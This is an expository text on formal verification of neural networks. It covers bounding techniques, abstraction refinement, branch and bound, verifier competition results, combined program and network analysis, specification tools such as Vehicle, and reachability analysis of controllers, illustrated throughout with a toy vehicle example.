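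For a deep network, the verifier starts from the formula for the output. It replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this for each earlier layer until the formula contains only the network's inputs. Each undecided unit needs its own l and h, which the verifier gets by bounding the earlier layers first. The choice of lower lines also affects the resulting bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes α,β-CROWN, a leading tool that tunes its bounds by gradient ascent and runs much of its computation on graphics processors.

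Ehlers's tool Planet used the same kind of lines, but passed them to a linear programming solver as constraints. This can give tighter bounds than substituting layer by layer, but each query takes much more computation. Other tools use geometric shapes to preserve the link between units. CORA and PyRAT, for example, use zonotopes, in which every value is a weighted sum of shared unknowns.

### A smaller network in place of the original

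Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, replace the network with a smaller one. They merge neurons so that the new network's output is at least as high as the original's for every input. If the smaller network never exceeds a limit, the original doesn't either. An upper bound is enough because they first rewrite the property as a question about whether a single output can exceed a limit, adding a few neurons if necessary.

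The method can safely merge two neurons only if they affect the output in the same direction. A single neuron may raise the output along one path and lower it along another, so the method first copies each neuron and divides its outgoing connections among the copies. Each copy then has outgoing weights of only one sign, and increasing its value either always raises the output or always lowers it. These two properties give four classes of neuron, and the copying makes the network up to four times as large.

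Merging neurons then shrinks the network. When two neurons of the same class push the output up, their replacement gets the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection and the sum of their weights on each outgoing connection. Its value is at least as high as either original neuron's value, so the output cannot fall. For neurons that push the output down, the replacement gets the smaller incoming weight instead. Merging can continue until every hidden layer has at most four neurons.

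Both ReLUs in the toy network push the output up, with an outgoing weight of 1. Their incoming weights are 2 and −2, and their constants are −1 and 1. Taking the larger of each and adding the outgoing weights gives a network with a single ReLU:

2 × ReLU(2x + 1).

For x from 0.25 to 0.8, this ranges from 3 to 5.2, a far worse bound than the 1.1 from intervals. The two ReLUs respond to x in opposite directions, so no single weight suits both. Elboher and colleagues propose merging the pairs whose incoming weights differ least, and this pair would be a poor choice by that criterion.

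The larger-weight rule also requires that the incoming values not be negative. At x = −1 the toy network returns 3 while the merged network returns 0, so the merged network is no longer an upper bound. Outputs of an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, but raw inputs can be. An auditor would have to shift such inputs to be non-negative first or leave the first hidden layer unmerged.

Later work varies the construction. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds an operation that deletes a neuron, and warns that undoing mergers and deletions without restriction can produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons with similar bounds and replaces some constants with intervals. The merged layer's output then contains the original layer's output, giving upper and lower bounds on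 it for the chosen set of inputs.

The table compares the results for the toy network on x from 0.25 to 0.8.

| Method | Upper bound on y | Proves y ≤ 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | 0.6 | yes |
| Intervals, whole range | 1.1 | no |
| Intervals, split at 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.6 | yes |
| Linear relaxation | 0.6 | yes |
| Both ReLUs merged | 5.2 | no |

### Letting counterexamples choose the refinement

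When an abstraction is too coarse to prove a claim, the violation it allows shows where it needs more detail. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, turns this into an algorithm:

1. Build an over-approximation of the system.
2. Check the claim on it. If the claim holds there, it holds for the real system, and the algorithm stops.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample and run the real system on it. If the real system also violates the claim, the claim is false, and the algorithm stops.
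4. If not, the counterexample is spurious. Refine the abstraction, preferably so as to exclude this counterexample, and return to step 2.

CEGAR comes from model checking, where engineers used it on programs and circuits with too many states to examine one by one. The lazy loop between a SAT solver and an arithmetic solver follows the same pattern.

The algorithm can abstract the rule instead of the network. Suppose an auditor of the toy system starts by dropping the rule's condition, so that the speed may be either 0 or y at any x from 0 to 0.8. This abstraction includes everything the real system does, but it also allows x = 0 with u = 1, which violates the claim. The counterexample is spurious because in the real system the rule fires at x = 0 and sets u to 0. The auditor then restores the condition, after which the network's output affects the speed only where x is at least 0.25.

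If the auditor bounds the network with intervals, the next check also fails, because the abstraction now allows a speed of 1.1 at x = 0.5, where the real network returns 0. This time the network's abstraction is too coarse, and the auditor refines it by splitting the range at 0.5. The third check proves the claim, after one refinement of the rule and one of the network. The auditor could tell from each counterexample which one to refine.

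Restoring a rule is also a reason to recompute the network's bounds. Straight lines calculated for the full range of x from 0 to 0.8 give y ≤ 1 − 0.5x, which is 0.875 at x = 0.25. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, even if the auditor then restricts x to at least 0.25. Recalculating the lines for x from 0.25 to 0.8 lowers the bound to 0.6.

Refining a merged network means splitting a merged neuron again. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which the original network returns −6 for the input (3, 1) and the merged one returns 6. Undoing part of the merging lowers the merged network's output to 1. If the claim were that the output never exceeds 3, (3, 1) would be a spurious counterexample before the refinement but not after it.

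Elboher and colleagues use the counterexample to choose which merged neuron to split off. For each original neuron and each of its incoming connections, they multiply how much merging changed the connection's weight by how much it changed the neuron's value on the counterexample. They split off the neuron with the largest product. In their example, the products for three merged neurons are 9, 0 and 4, so the first becomes separate again. The process must end if the underlying solver always finishes, because only finitely many mergers can be undone.

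Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks with Marabou as the solver and a limit of 20 hours per query. On 90 queries about the networks' advisories, Marabou solved 35 alone and 58 with merging. Where both approaches succeeded, merging cut the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The merged networks that settled these queries averaged 385 neurons, more than the original 310, so size cannot explain the gain. They suggest that many of the original neurons were still merged.

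The result was different for 900 queries about whether a small change to the input could change the advisory. The merging version cut the median time from 15.07 seconds to 0.026 but solved only 805 queries, while Marabou solved 893. A likely reason is that the preparation step turns 300 hidden neurons into as many as 1,200, so if refinement has to undo most of the mergers, the solver faces a harder problem than the original. An auditor could reasonably run both versions in parallel and use the first result.

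### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers refine the approximation by splitting the input set, a method called branch and bound. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole set. If that bound is tight enough to prove the claim, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it may test a few concrete inputs for a real violation, then divides the set and repeats the process on each part. The claim is proved once every part has a good enough bound. Splitting the toy range at 0.5 was one step of this procedure.

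Dividing the input range works well when the network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five measurements that an ACAS Xu network receives gives 32 parts. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range would give 2^3072 parts. For image networks, verifiers usually split on a ReLU instead, with one part where it is active and one where it is inactive. PyRAT does both, splitting inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger ones. The number of parts still grows exponentially in the worst case, but the method is useful because good bounds let the verifier settle most parts long before it has split on every ReLU.

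After a split, the verifier also has to apply the split's condition to the rest of the calculation. Suppose it splits on the first ReLU of the toy network. In the part where that ReLU is active, x must be at least 0.5, so the second ReLU returns 0. An interval calculation that fixes the first ReLU as active but leaves x between 0.25 and 0.8 still gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method that builds these split conditions into the linear bounds. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, presents an addition that uses linear constraints to remove portions of a part that need no further work. In the competition report, the team reports that this addition reduced both problem size and running time by more than half on a set of stability proofs for neural controllers.

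### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the annual contest for neural network verifiers, is the best public source on their current performance. Seven tools completed the 2025 edition. Each instance has a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must prove the property or produce a counterexample. The time limits in one benchmark total at most six hours. The organisers run the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, the best of which has a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

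α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It has won every edition since 2021, according to Zhou and colleagues. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT solved 2,437. NeuralSAT keeps the conflict-driven loop of an SMT solver but checks infeasibility with network abstraction, so lazy solving is still competitive when the bounds are good. Kaulen and colleagues nevertheless see the best tools converging on linear bounds and branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

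The overall rate of 95% says little about any particular network, as a selection of benchmarks shows.

| Benchmark | Property | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | rephrased sentences keep their class | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 20 s each |
| ACAS Xu | advisories suit the situation | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 116 s each |
| ViT | small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 | 100 s each |
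| CIFAR-100 | same | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 100 s each |
| TinyImageNet | same | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 100 s each |
| VGGNet16 | same, for one pixel up to all of them | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 6 h for the set |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights. ViT and VGGNet16 are in the extended track, which contains benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted to include in the regular track.

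The safeNLP benchmark supplies 40% of the regular instances, and its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. All 124 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved in the regular track came from image classifiers. Tools have improved greatly on ACAS Xu. Three tools solved all 186 instances when given less than two minutes for each, whereas Marabou had solved only 35 of Elboher and colleagues' 90 queries, drawn from the same list of properties, when given 20 hours for each.

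Size alone predicts difficulty poorly. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger ViT network, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGGNet16 instance and only 62.5% of the ViT ones. This is partly because some VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel change. The ViT networks are small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The proposers also removed most of the easier ViT instances, which a simple bounding method could prove or an attack could refute.

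The properties go well beyond image labels. One benchmark tests whether a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts responds in the right direction when a sensor reading shifts. Others concern prediction errors in database software, malware detection, power-grid limits, and whether a controller keeps a system stable. Some properties are very narrow. The Metaroom benchmark covers camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre, so a high score on it guarantees little about a moving robot.

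Networks with logic between them fit the format badly. ACAS Xu uses its previous advisory to choose which network to run. A database index in the NN4Sys benchmark originally made a similar choice, using one network's output to select among several others. The benchmark's proposers found this kind of switch inconvenient or unsupported, so they trained one larger network to replace the whole arrangement. The competition therefore mostly measures how well tools verify a learned component, and an auditor can't assume the same solve rates for a combined system.

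The tools' developers also tune their settings for the contest, and many of the tools need this tuning. NeuralSAT's developers say it is an exception because it can run without tuning. Someone who applies the other tools to an unfamiliar network may get worse results than the rankings suggest.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the following edition, held in Lisbon. The aim was again to compare the tools' scalability and speed. The competition used standard file formats, and the organisers ran every tool on the same cloud service.

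Frontier language models are still far too large to verify this way. Their developers often keep parameter counts secret, but OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020 and Moonshot AI's openly released Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025. VGGNet16, the largest network in the 2025 competition, is about 1,300 times smaller than GPT-3 and 7,000 times smaller than Kimi K2. The ViT networks are a fairer comparison because they are also transformers, and they are about 13 million times smaller than Kimi K2. In safeNLP, a language model converts sentences into lists of numbers, but the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. If the language model places a harmful sentence outside the region that the auditor checked, the proof does not cover that sentence.

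### The cost of coarse bounds

Because over-approximation is sound, coarse bounds such as 1.1 and 5.2 for the toy network lead to the answer "unknown" and never to a false proof. A verifier can therefore start with the crudest bounds and compute tighter ones only where necessary.

An estimate that might be too low cannot prove that a network stays within a limit. SobolBox, one of the 2025 competitors, estimates a network's output range by sampling its inputs and searching near the most extreme results. Its developers acknowledge that its proofs are unsound. Sampling the toy network at x = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gives a highest speed of 0.4, which would appear to support a limit of 0.5, although the true maximum is 0.6. Under the organisers' main scoring, SobolBox gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and none for "unknown",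 and deducts 150 for a wrong answer, such as a false proof. SoundnessBench, a benchmark made up entirely of false claims, is designed to catch such proofs.

An operator who needs a proof before deployment has to reject any system whose result is "unknown", so coarse bounds can make the operator reject safe ones. The auditor can sometimes accept a weaker claim. For example, the interval bound proves that the toy system's speed never exceeds 1.1, which would be enough if the vehicle could stop safely from that speed.

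Developers can also change the network to make it easier to verify. The ViT proposers made their two transformers shallow and narrow, replaced one of the standard operations, and trained one of the transformers partly to have tight interval bounds. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A network that is easier to verify may therefore be worse at its task, and a robustness proof shows only that the network's label stays the same when the image changes slightly, not that the label is correct.

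## Checking rules and networks in one analysis

A network verifier checks properties of a network's inputs and outputs. Operators usually want to know about the whole program, for example whether a vehicle can ever hit a wall. The answer depends on which inputs the program sends to the network and what it does with the outputs, so an auditor has to analyse the program and the network together.

### Programs that call a network

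Many verification tools for ordinary software use abstract interpretation, which tracks a set of possible values for each variable, such as a range, and works out how each instruction changes that set. The result is an over-approximation, like the bounds that network verifiers compute.

When such a tool reaches a call to a network, it can treat the result as any possible number. This is sound but usually too coarse to prove anything. In the toy system, u could then be any number whenever the rule does not fire. A network verifier, in turn, has no information about the program, so it has to allow for every possible input.

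Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, connected a program analyser to a network analyser. When the program analyser reaches a call to the network, it passes the current ranges of the inputs to the network analyser, which returns ranges for the outputs. The program analyser then continues with those ranges. If the toy system were written as a program, it would call the network only if x is at least 0.25. The program analyser would therefore pass on the range from 0.25 to 0.8, linear bounds would give an output of at most 0.6, and the claim that u never exceeds 0.7 would follow.

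In a loop, the network's output affects its next input, so the exchange has to happen again on every pass. Suppose the toy program runs repeatedly and each pass lowers x by half the commanded speed. If x starts between 0.7 and 0.8, the first call returns a speed between 0.4 and 0.6, which puts the new x between 0.4 and 0.6. The network returns at most 0.2 for that range. An analyser that reused the first output range would be unsound, because every real run reaches x = 0.5, where the network returns 0, which is outside the first output range.

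The analyser goes through the loop repeatedly, adding new values to its ranges, until a pass adds nothing. The ranges then cover any number of passes. In the toy loop, x never rises above 0.8 and the rule handles everything below 0.25, so the speed stays at or below 0.6 however long the program runs.

Christakis and colleagues tested the method on 26 variants of Racetrack, a benchmark in which a vehicle crosses a grid to a goal without hitting an obstacle. For up to 50 steps, a network with 14 inputs chooses one of nine accelerations, and about 400 lines of C code move the vehicle and check for crashes. To make the task harder, most of the variants let the program cancel the network's acceleration at any step, except close to obstacles. The number of possible paths then grows exponentially with the number of steps, too quickly to check them one by one.

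The form in which the tools exchange results mattered a great deal. Suppose the network can choose only moves 1 and 7. An analyser that stores a single range has to record "1 to 7", which adds five moves the network would never make, and one of them may lead into a wall. This imprecision was enough to make the proofs on Racetrack fail, so the team used an analyser that can store several separate ranges. They also had to add a precise way of reading the map, because standard methods merge many cells of a stored table into one summary, which can make an open cell look like an obstacle.

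The smallest map has 233 possible starting cells. The combined analysis proved that the vehicle reaches the goal from 216 of them and avoids a crash from one more. On a larger map, it found proofs for 455 of 549 cells. Without the network analysis, the same program analyser could not even prove crash avoidance from any cell on any map. A cell without a proof may be unsafe or just too hard for the method to analyse.

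Analysing each starting cell on the smallest map took about 15 minutes, and the network accounted for only 30% of that. The surrounding program can therefore take up most of the analysis time, and extra safety code adds to it. In some variants, the controller simulates up to three further moves and reverses the acceleration if the simulation predicts a crash. The analysis could then prove some additional cells, but the average time per cell rose from 28 to 107 minutes. It could prove a few cells with one move of lookahead but not with three, because the longer program was harder to analyse precisely.

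### When the specification needs a network too

Racetrack's map defines an obstacle exactly. Nobody can write a similar definition of a stop sign in terms of pixels, because signs vary in position, angle, lighting and wear. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using a second network as the definition. If f is the network that drives and g is a reference network trained to recognise stop signs, the rule becomes:

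for every image x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

Their specification language states such a property in three parts: a condition on the inputs (here, that both networks receive the same image), the runs of the networks, and a condition on the outputs. Their tool checks the property by writing both networks as constraints over the same input variables, then using a solver to search for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs anything except decelerate. If no such image exists, the property holds. Xie and colleagues built the tool by extending Marabou, the exact solver, to accept several networks at once.

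The proof's implications for real stop signs depend on g. The proof shows that f decelerates for every image in which g detects a stop sign. The operator wants f to decelerate for every image that really shows one, which follows only if g never misses a sign. Even if g misses some, f's failure rate on real signs cannot exceed g's miss rate, because f can fail to decelerate for a real sign only when g has missed it. If g misses one sign in 200 under certain driving conditions, f fails to decelerate for at most one in 200 under the same conditions.

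An auditor could also estimate f's failure rate without a proof, by running f on labelled photographs. The proof is most useful when g has been tested far more than f. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks, and one well-tested g could then be used to check many manufacturers' controllers. They also advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture. Otherwise both networks may miss the same signs, and the solver won't report those failures. Conversely, if g mistakes a red advertisement for a stop sign, the solver will report a violation when f correctly drives past it.

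The experiments used image classifiers instead of driving controllers. The property closest to the stop-sign rule required the main network to label an image as a particular digit or traffic sign whenever a reference network detected it. These networks had three hidden layers of at most 12 units each, and the traffic-sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels. For handwritten digits, the tool found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. For traffic signs, it proved the property for all ten kinds of sign, using five separately trained sets of networks.

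Such complete agreement is surprising because the property covers every possible input, including random noise. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the images explains it. It could also be that some of the reference networks never output "yes", which would make the property hold whatever the main network does. The paper reports no check for this, although finding one image for which g outputs "yes" would rule it out for that network.

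A reference network can also limit a claim to realistic inputs. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it, which tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Their requirement that the main network be confident applies only to images that the autoencoder rebuilds well. Counterexamples for the digit networks were often random noise without this condition, but the ones they show with it look much more like digits, which makes them more useful to a developer. However, a proof under this condition doesn't cover any realistic image that the autoencoder rebuilds badly.

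### Rules that calculate with probabilities

The stop-sign rule treats detection as a yes-or-no answer, but many systems pass a network's probabilities into their rules. The dashcam system of Manginas and colleagues, for example, uses a short formula to turn four probabilities from its network into the probability that its driving rules hold. A program compiles larger sets of rules once into a circuit, in which "and" becomes multiplication, "or" becomes addition, and "not p" becomes 1 − p. The program arranges the circuit so that it only adds alternatives that can't be true at the same time, because adding overlapping ones would count some situations twice.

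If each pixel can change slightly, each of the network's probabilities can vary within some range. The verifier must find the lowest probability the rules can then produce. Each probability appears in the formula only to the first power, so if the others stay fixed, the result changes along a straight line. The result's lowest and highest values therefore occur where every probability is at one end of its range. Four probabilities give 16 combinations to check, but fifty give more than 10^15.

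Without compilation, computing the probability for even one combination can take a very long time, because it means adding up the weights of all the situations that satisfy the rules. Manginas and colleagues describe the whole task as NP^#P-hard (equivalently, NP^PP-hard). It is a search through exponentially many candidates, and testing even one is a hard counting problem.

Their argument describes such a search but does not show that there is no shortcut. The hardness of a well-known problem called E-MAJSAT supplies the missing evidence. E-MAJSAT asks whether someone can set certain variables in a logical formula so that more than half of the possible settings of the remaining variables make it true. If the variables that can be set range from 0 to 1 and the others are fixed at 0.5, this becomes the question of whether a rule's probability can exceed one half. E-MAJSAT is NP^PP-complete,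 meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class NP^PP. Bounding the rules' probability is therefore at least as hard. It is also NP^PP-complete, because guessing a combination and then counting is enough to solve it. Compiling the rules does the counting once in advance, but every new image still requires a search through combinations.

Manginas and colleagues avoid the search by attaching the circuit to the networks as extra layers. They save the result in ONNX, the file format that most network verifiers read, and a verifier passes intervals from the pixels to the final probability. This is sound, but it can lose precision in the rules as well as in the networks. For example, p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 0.5 always equals 0.5, but if p is between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives a range from 0.4 to 0.6 because it treats the two appearances of p as unrelated.

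To measure this loss, the team used a system that reads several handwritten digits and calculates the probability of each possible sum. They compared a method that uses intervals for both the network and the rules with a slower one that uses intervals for the network but an exact optimiser for the rules. The table gives the average bounds on the probability of the correct sum when each pixel value can change by up to 0.001.

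| Digits in the sum | Intervals throughout | Exact calculation for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.982 | 0.871–0.981 |
| 3 | 0.815–0.974 | 0.815–0.972 |
| 4 | 0.763–0.965 | 0.764–0.962 |
| 5 | 0.716–0.958 | 0.731–0.928 |

The loss grows with the size of the circuit but stays small. With two digits, both methods certified the same share of cases, and with four digits the shares differed by only 0.12 percentage points. The interval method was much faster. When pixels could move by 0.01, the exact method verified no cases with five or six digits within 72 hours, even with up to 1,024 threads available. The interval method finished every experiment on one thread. On the dashcam system, which takes colour images of 240 by 320 pixels, it took about 0.09 seconds per image.

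Marabou took minutes for each digit image and checked only the network, because it does not support softmax, the operation that turns a network's scores into probabilities. The comparison shows that intervals are far faster than an exact solver, but it leaves out the linear bounds that the best verifiers use, which are tighter than intervals and still much faster than exact solving. Manginas and colleagues list tighter bounds as future work, and the dashcam system needs them. On that system, treating the rules exactly gave nearly the same results as using intervals, so the failure to certify any image at the largest pixel change came from the networks or their bounds.

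### The embedding gap, worked through

Joining the rules to the network in one analysis does not ensure that both use the same units. The car example of Daggitt and colleagues shows how easily a correct proof can concern the wrong thing. The edges of its road are 3 metres from the centre, and its position sensor can be wrong by 0.25 metres. Let s be the current reading, t the previous one and v the change in sideways velocity that the network recommends. The proof that the car stays on the road needs the network to satisfy this condition:

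if s and t are both between −3.25 and 3.25, then v + 2s − t is between −1.25 and 1.25.

The network never receives s or t. The program first converts readings between −4 and 4 metres into numbers between 0 and 1, using a = (s + 4)/8 for the current reading and b = (t + 4)/8 for the previous one. Substituting s = 8a − 4 and t = 8b − 4 turns the condition into one that a network verifier can check:

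if a and b are both between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then v + 16a − 8b is between 2.75 and 5.25.

None of the numbers from the original condition remains visible, so a road-safety engineer could not tell whether the new condition is right.

Suppose the verifier proves this second condition, but the software in the car converts readings between −5 and 5 metres, so that a = (s + 5)/10 and b = (t + 5)/10. In metres, the proved condition then means that v + 1.6s − 0.8t is between −1.25 and 1.25. If both readings are 3 metres, at the edge of the road, this allows any v from −3.65 to −1.15. The road proof needs v to be between −4.25 and −1.75. Every step of the verifier's proof would be correct, but a network that recommends −1.2 would pass verification and still steer back too weakly for the safety argument to hold.

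The usual practice makes such mistakes likely. A team needs one tool to train a network to follow a rule, another to verify that it does, and a third to use the result in a proof about the whole system. Each tool has its own input format, so the team writes the specification three times and judges informally whether the versions agree.

### What Vehicle does and what it leaves to trust

Vehicle is a specification language designed to remove this duplication. The user writes the condition once, in metres, together with the function that normalises the readings. A compiler produces the other versions. For verification, it does the kind of algebra shown above and sends the result to Marabou as two queries, one for each way of breaking the condition. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back into metres. For the proof about the car, it exports the condition to Agda, a program for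 writing and checking mathematical proofs. Daggitt and colleagues used Agda to prove that any controller satisfying the condition keeps the car on the road.

For training, Vehicle turns the condition into a number that measures how badly the network violates it, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce that number. This makes the network more likely to satisfy the condition but does not guarantee it, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

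How logic is translated into a number strongly affects how often that check succeeds. If a specification requires both A and B, one option is to count only the worse of the two violations, but training then gets no signal about the other. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) use smooth operations that respond to both. They trained networks with several such methods and checked them with Marabou through Vehicle. One constraint on clothing images required mistakes to stay within a broad category, so that the network might confuse two kinds of shoe but not a shoe with a shirt. The new method reached a verified rate of 97.4%, compared with 31.0% for an earlier method, DL2. For the constraint that small pixel changes must not alter how the network classifies a digit, the new method's verified rate was 46.0%, with wide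 variation (±23.2), compared with 0% for training on data alone.

Vehicle keeps the three versions of the specification consistent, but it works only from the specification and the network file. Somebody still has to confirm that the software deployed in the car normalises readings as the specification does. If the specification used a range of −4 to 4 metres and the car used −5 to 5, Vehicle would not detect the mismatch.

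The Agda proof also depends on Vehicle and Marabou being correct. A large network is too big to represent in Agda, so Agda accepts Vehicle's result that the network satisfies the condition without checking it, and Vehicle relies on Marabou for that result. Vehicle stores a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the network file it verified. If someone retrains the network, the Agda proof stops working until they verify the network again. The hash prevents the use of an outdated result, but it can't detect an error in the verification. Daggitt and colleagues are looking for ways to have the verifier produce certificates that Agda could check itself. They have proved that the translations for training and verification are correct, but have not proved this for the export to Agda. Their proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while real networks use rounded numbers.

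Vehicle can verify only what Marabou can check, so the conditions must be linear and cannot mix "for every" with "there exists". A user can still write a specification that multiplies two unknown quantities, or one such as "for every position there is a safe steering command". The compiler cannot translate such a specification for Marabou and reports where the problem is.

Vehicle's biggest restriction is that someone must be able to write the condition down. This is possible for a distance in metres but not for a pedestrian in a camera image, and Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle is therefore not easy to apply to computer vision or language. A rule about pedestrians would need a reference network like the one for stop signs, and an auditor would have to find out how many pedestrians that network misses.

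## Systems that act over time: reachable sets and safe envelopes

The toy system never commands a speed above 0.7, but it can still hit the obstacle. Suppose it runs in the same loop as before, where each step lowers x by half the commanded speed. If the vehicle starts at x = 0.25, the rule does not fire, because it stops the vehicle only when x is below 0.25. The network returns a speed of 0.5, which lowers x to 0, and the vehicle hits the obstacle. A vehicle that starts at x = 0.375 moves to 0.25 in the first step and hits the obstacle in the second.

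Every command in these runs satisfied the claim about speed. But that claim limits each decision separately, and a collision depends on where the decisions together take the vehicle. To rule out collisions, an auditor needs a claim about positions, such as "x always stays above 0", and has to analyse the vehicle's motion along with its software. Reachability analysis does this by following the set of all possible states forward in time. Alternatively, the auditor can prove that a certain range of actions is safe in each state, then prove that the network's actions always stay within that range.

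### Motion, modes and guards

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete modes. Within a mode, equations describe how quantities such as position and speed change. A guard is a condition on those quantities that makes the system switch modes. The toy vehicle has a driving mode and a stopped mode, with the guard x < 0.25 between them. In the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, the previous advisory acts as a mode, because it determines which network runs next.

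Model checkers, which search every state of a system for a violation, mostly need a finite or countable set of states. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) explains that engineers therefore usually cannot apply them directly to physical systems, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Guards add a further difficulty because they can send almost identical states to very different places. For example, the toy vehicle moves to 0 if it starts at x = 0.25 but stays where it is if it starts at x = 0.249.

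### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach:

1. Begin with the set of starting states.
2. Wherever the set crosses a guard, split it so that each piece lies in a single mode.
3. Bound the commands that the network can give for each piece.
4. Bound the motion that those commands can cause until the next decision.
5. Check the result against the specification and return to step 2.

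Each bound is an over-approximation, so the system is safe for as long as the computed set contains no unsafe state. A careful analysis also covers the time between decisions, which the robot study by Sun and colleagues did not.

From any start between 0.7 and 0.8, the toy vehicle moves to 0.5 in one step and stays there. An analysis that stores only intervals gives a very different result.

| Step | Real position | Computed range |
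|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.6 |

After four steps the computed range includes contact, although the real vehicle stopped at 0.5 three steps earlier. The error starts in the first step, where the calculation combines the lowest position, 0.7, with the highest speed, 0.6, which occurs only at 0.8. Each later step starts from a range that is already too wide. In the fourth step the range crosses the guard, so the analysis splits it at 0.25. The upper piece includes x = 0.25, from which a vehicle would hit the obstacle.

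Keeping the speed as a formula in x avoids this. For x between 0.7 and 0.8, the speed is exactly 2x − 1, and substituting that into the equation of motion gives x − (2x − 1)/2, which is exactly 0.5. CROWN-Reach, a tool related to the network verifier α,β-CROWN, takes a similar approach. It combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which describe the motion by a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error.

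### How the error grows

Some error remains in most real systems, and a short calculation shows how it builds up. Let e(t) be the largest distance after t steps between a real state and the state that the simplified model has in its place. Suppose one step of the real system can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L. Suppose also that if the real system and the model start a step from the same state, they end it at most c apart. The error after the next step then consists of the old error, stretched by at most L, and a new error of at most c:

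e(t+1) ≤ L e(t) + c.

If the initial error is zero, then e(1) ≤ c, e(2) ≤ Lc + c, and e(3) ≤ L²c + Lc + c. After t steps the bound is c times the sum 1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1). For any L other than 1, this gives

e(t) ≤ c(L^t − 1)/(L − 1).

With L = 1.1 and c = 0.01, the bound is 0.57 after 20 steps and 11.6 after 50. Halving c with a more precise model halves the bound, but about seven more steps double it again, because 1.1^7 is about 1.95.

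The value of L matters more. If L = 1, the bound grows by c per step and reaches only 0.5 after 50 steps. If L = 0.9, it never exceeds c/(1 − L), which is 0.1, however long the system runs. A controller that brings nearby states closer together is therefore much easier to analyse. The toy vehicle does this above x = 0.5, where every position leads to 0.5 and L is 0. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the next position is 2x − 0.5, so L is 2 and errors double at every step. Two states on opposite sides of the guard can be arbitrarily close and still end up 0.25 apart, so no value of L works across it and the analysis has to split the set there.

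The formula gives an upper limit. Errors from different steps may partly cancel in practice, but a proof cannot assume this unless the analysis tracks how the errors are related.

### What reachability tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that analyse hybrid systems, and one of its categories covers neural networks in closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results in that category, from four tools on twelve benchmarks. All the tools ran on the same hardware, and the organisers do not rank them. The table shows a selection of the results.

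| Benchmark | Time covered | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 50 | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 5 s | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 6 s | 30 | CORA proved it in 412 s and CROWN-Reach in 135 s |
| Same task, training for robustness | 6 s | 30 | all four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
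| Airplane | 2 s | 20 | three tools found a violation |
| Cart balancing a pole | 10 s | 500 | CORA proved it for starting ranges 40% as wide |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | no tool proved it for the full starting set |

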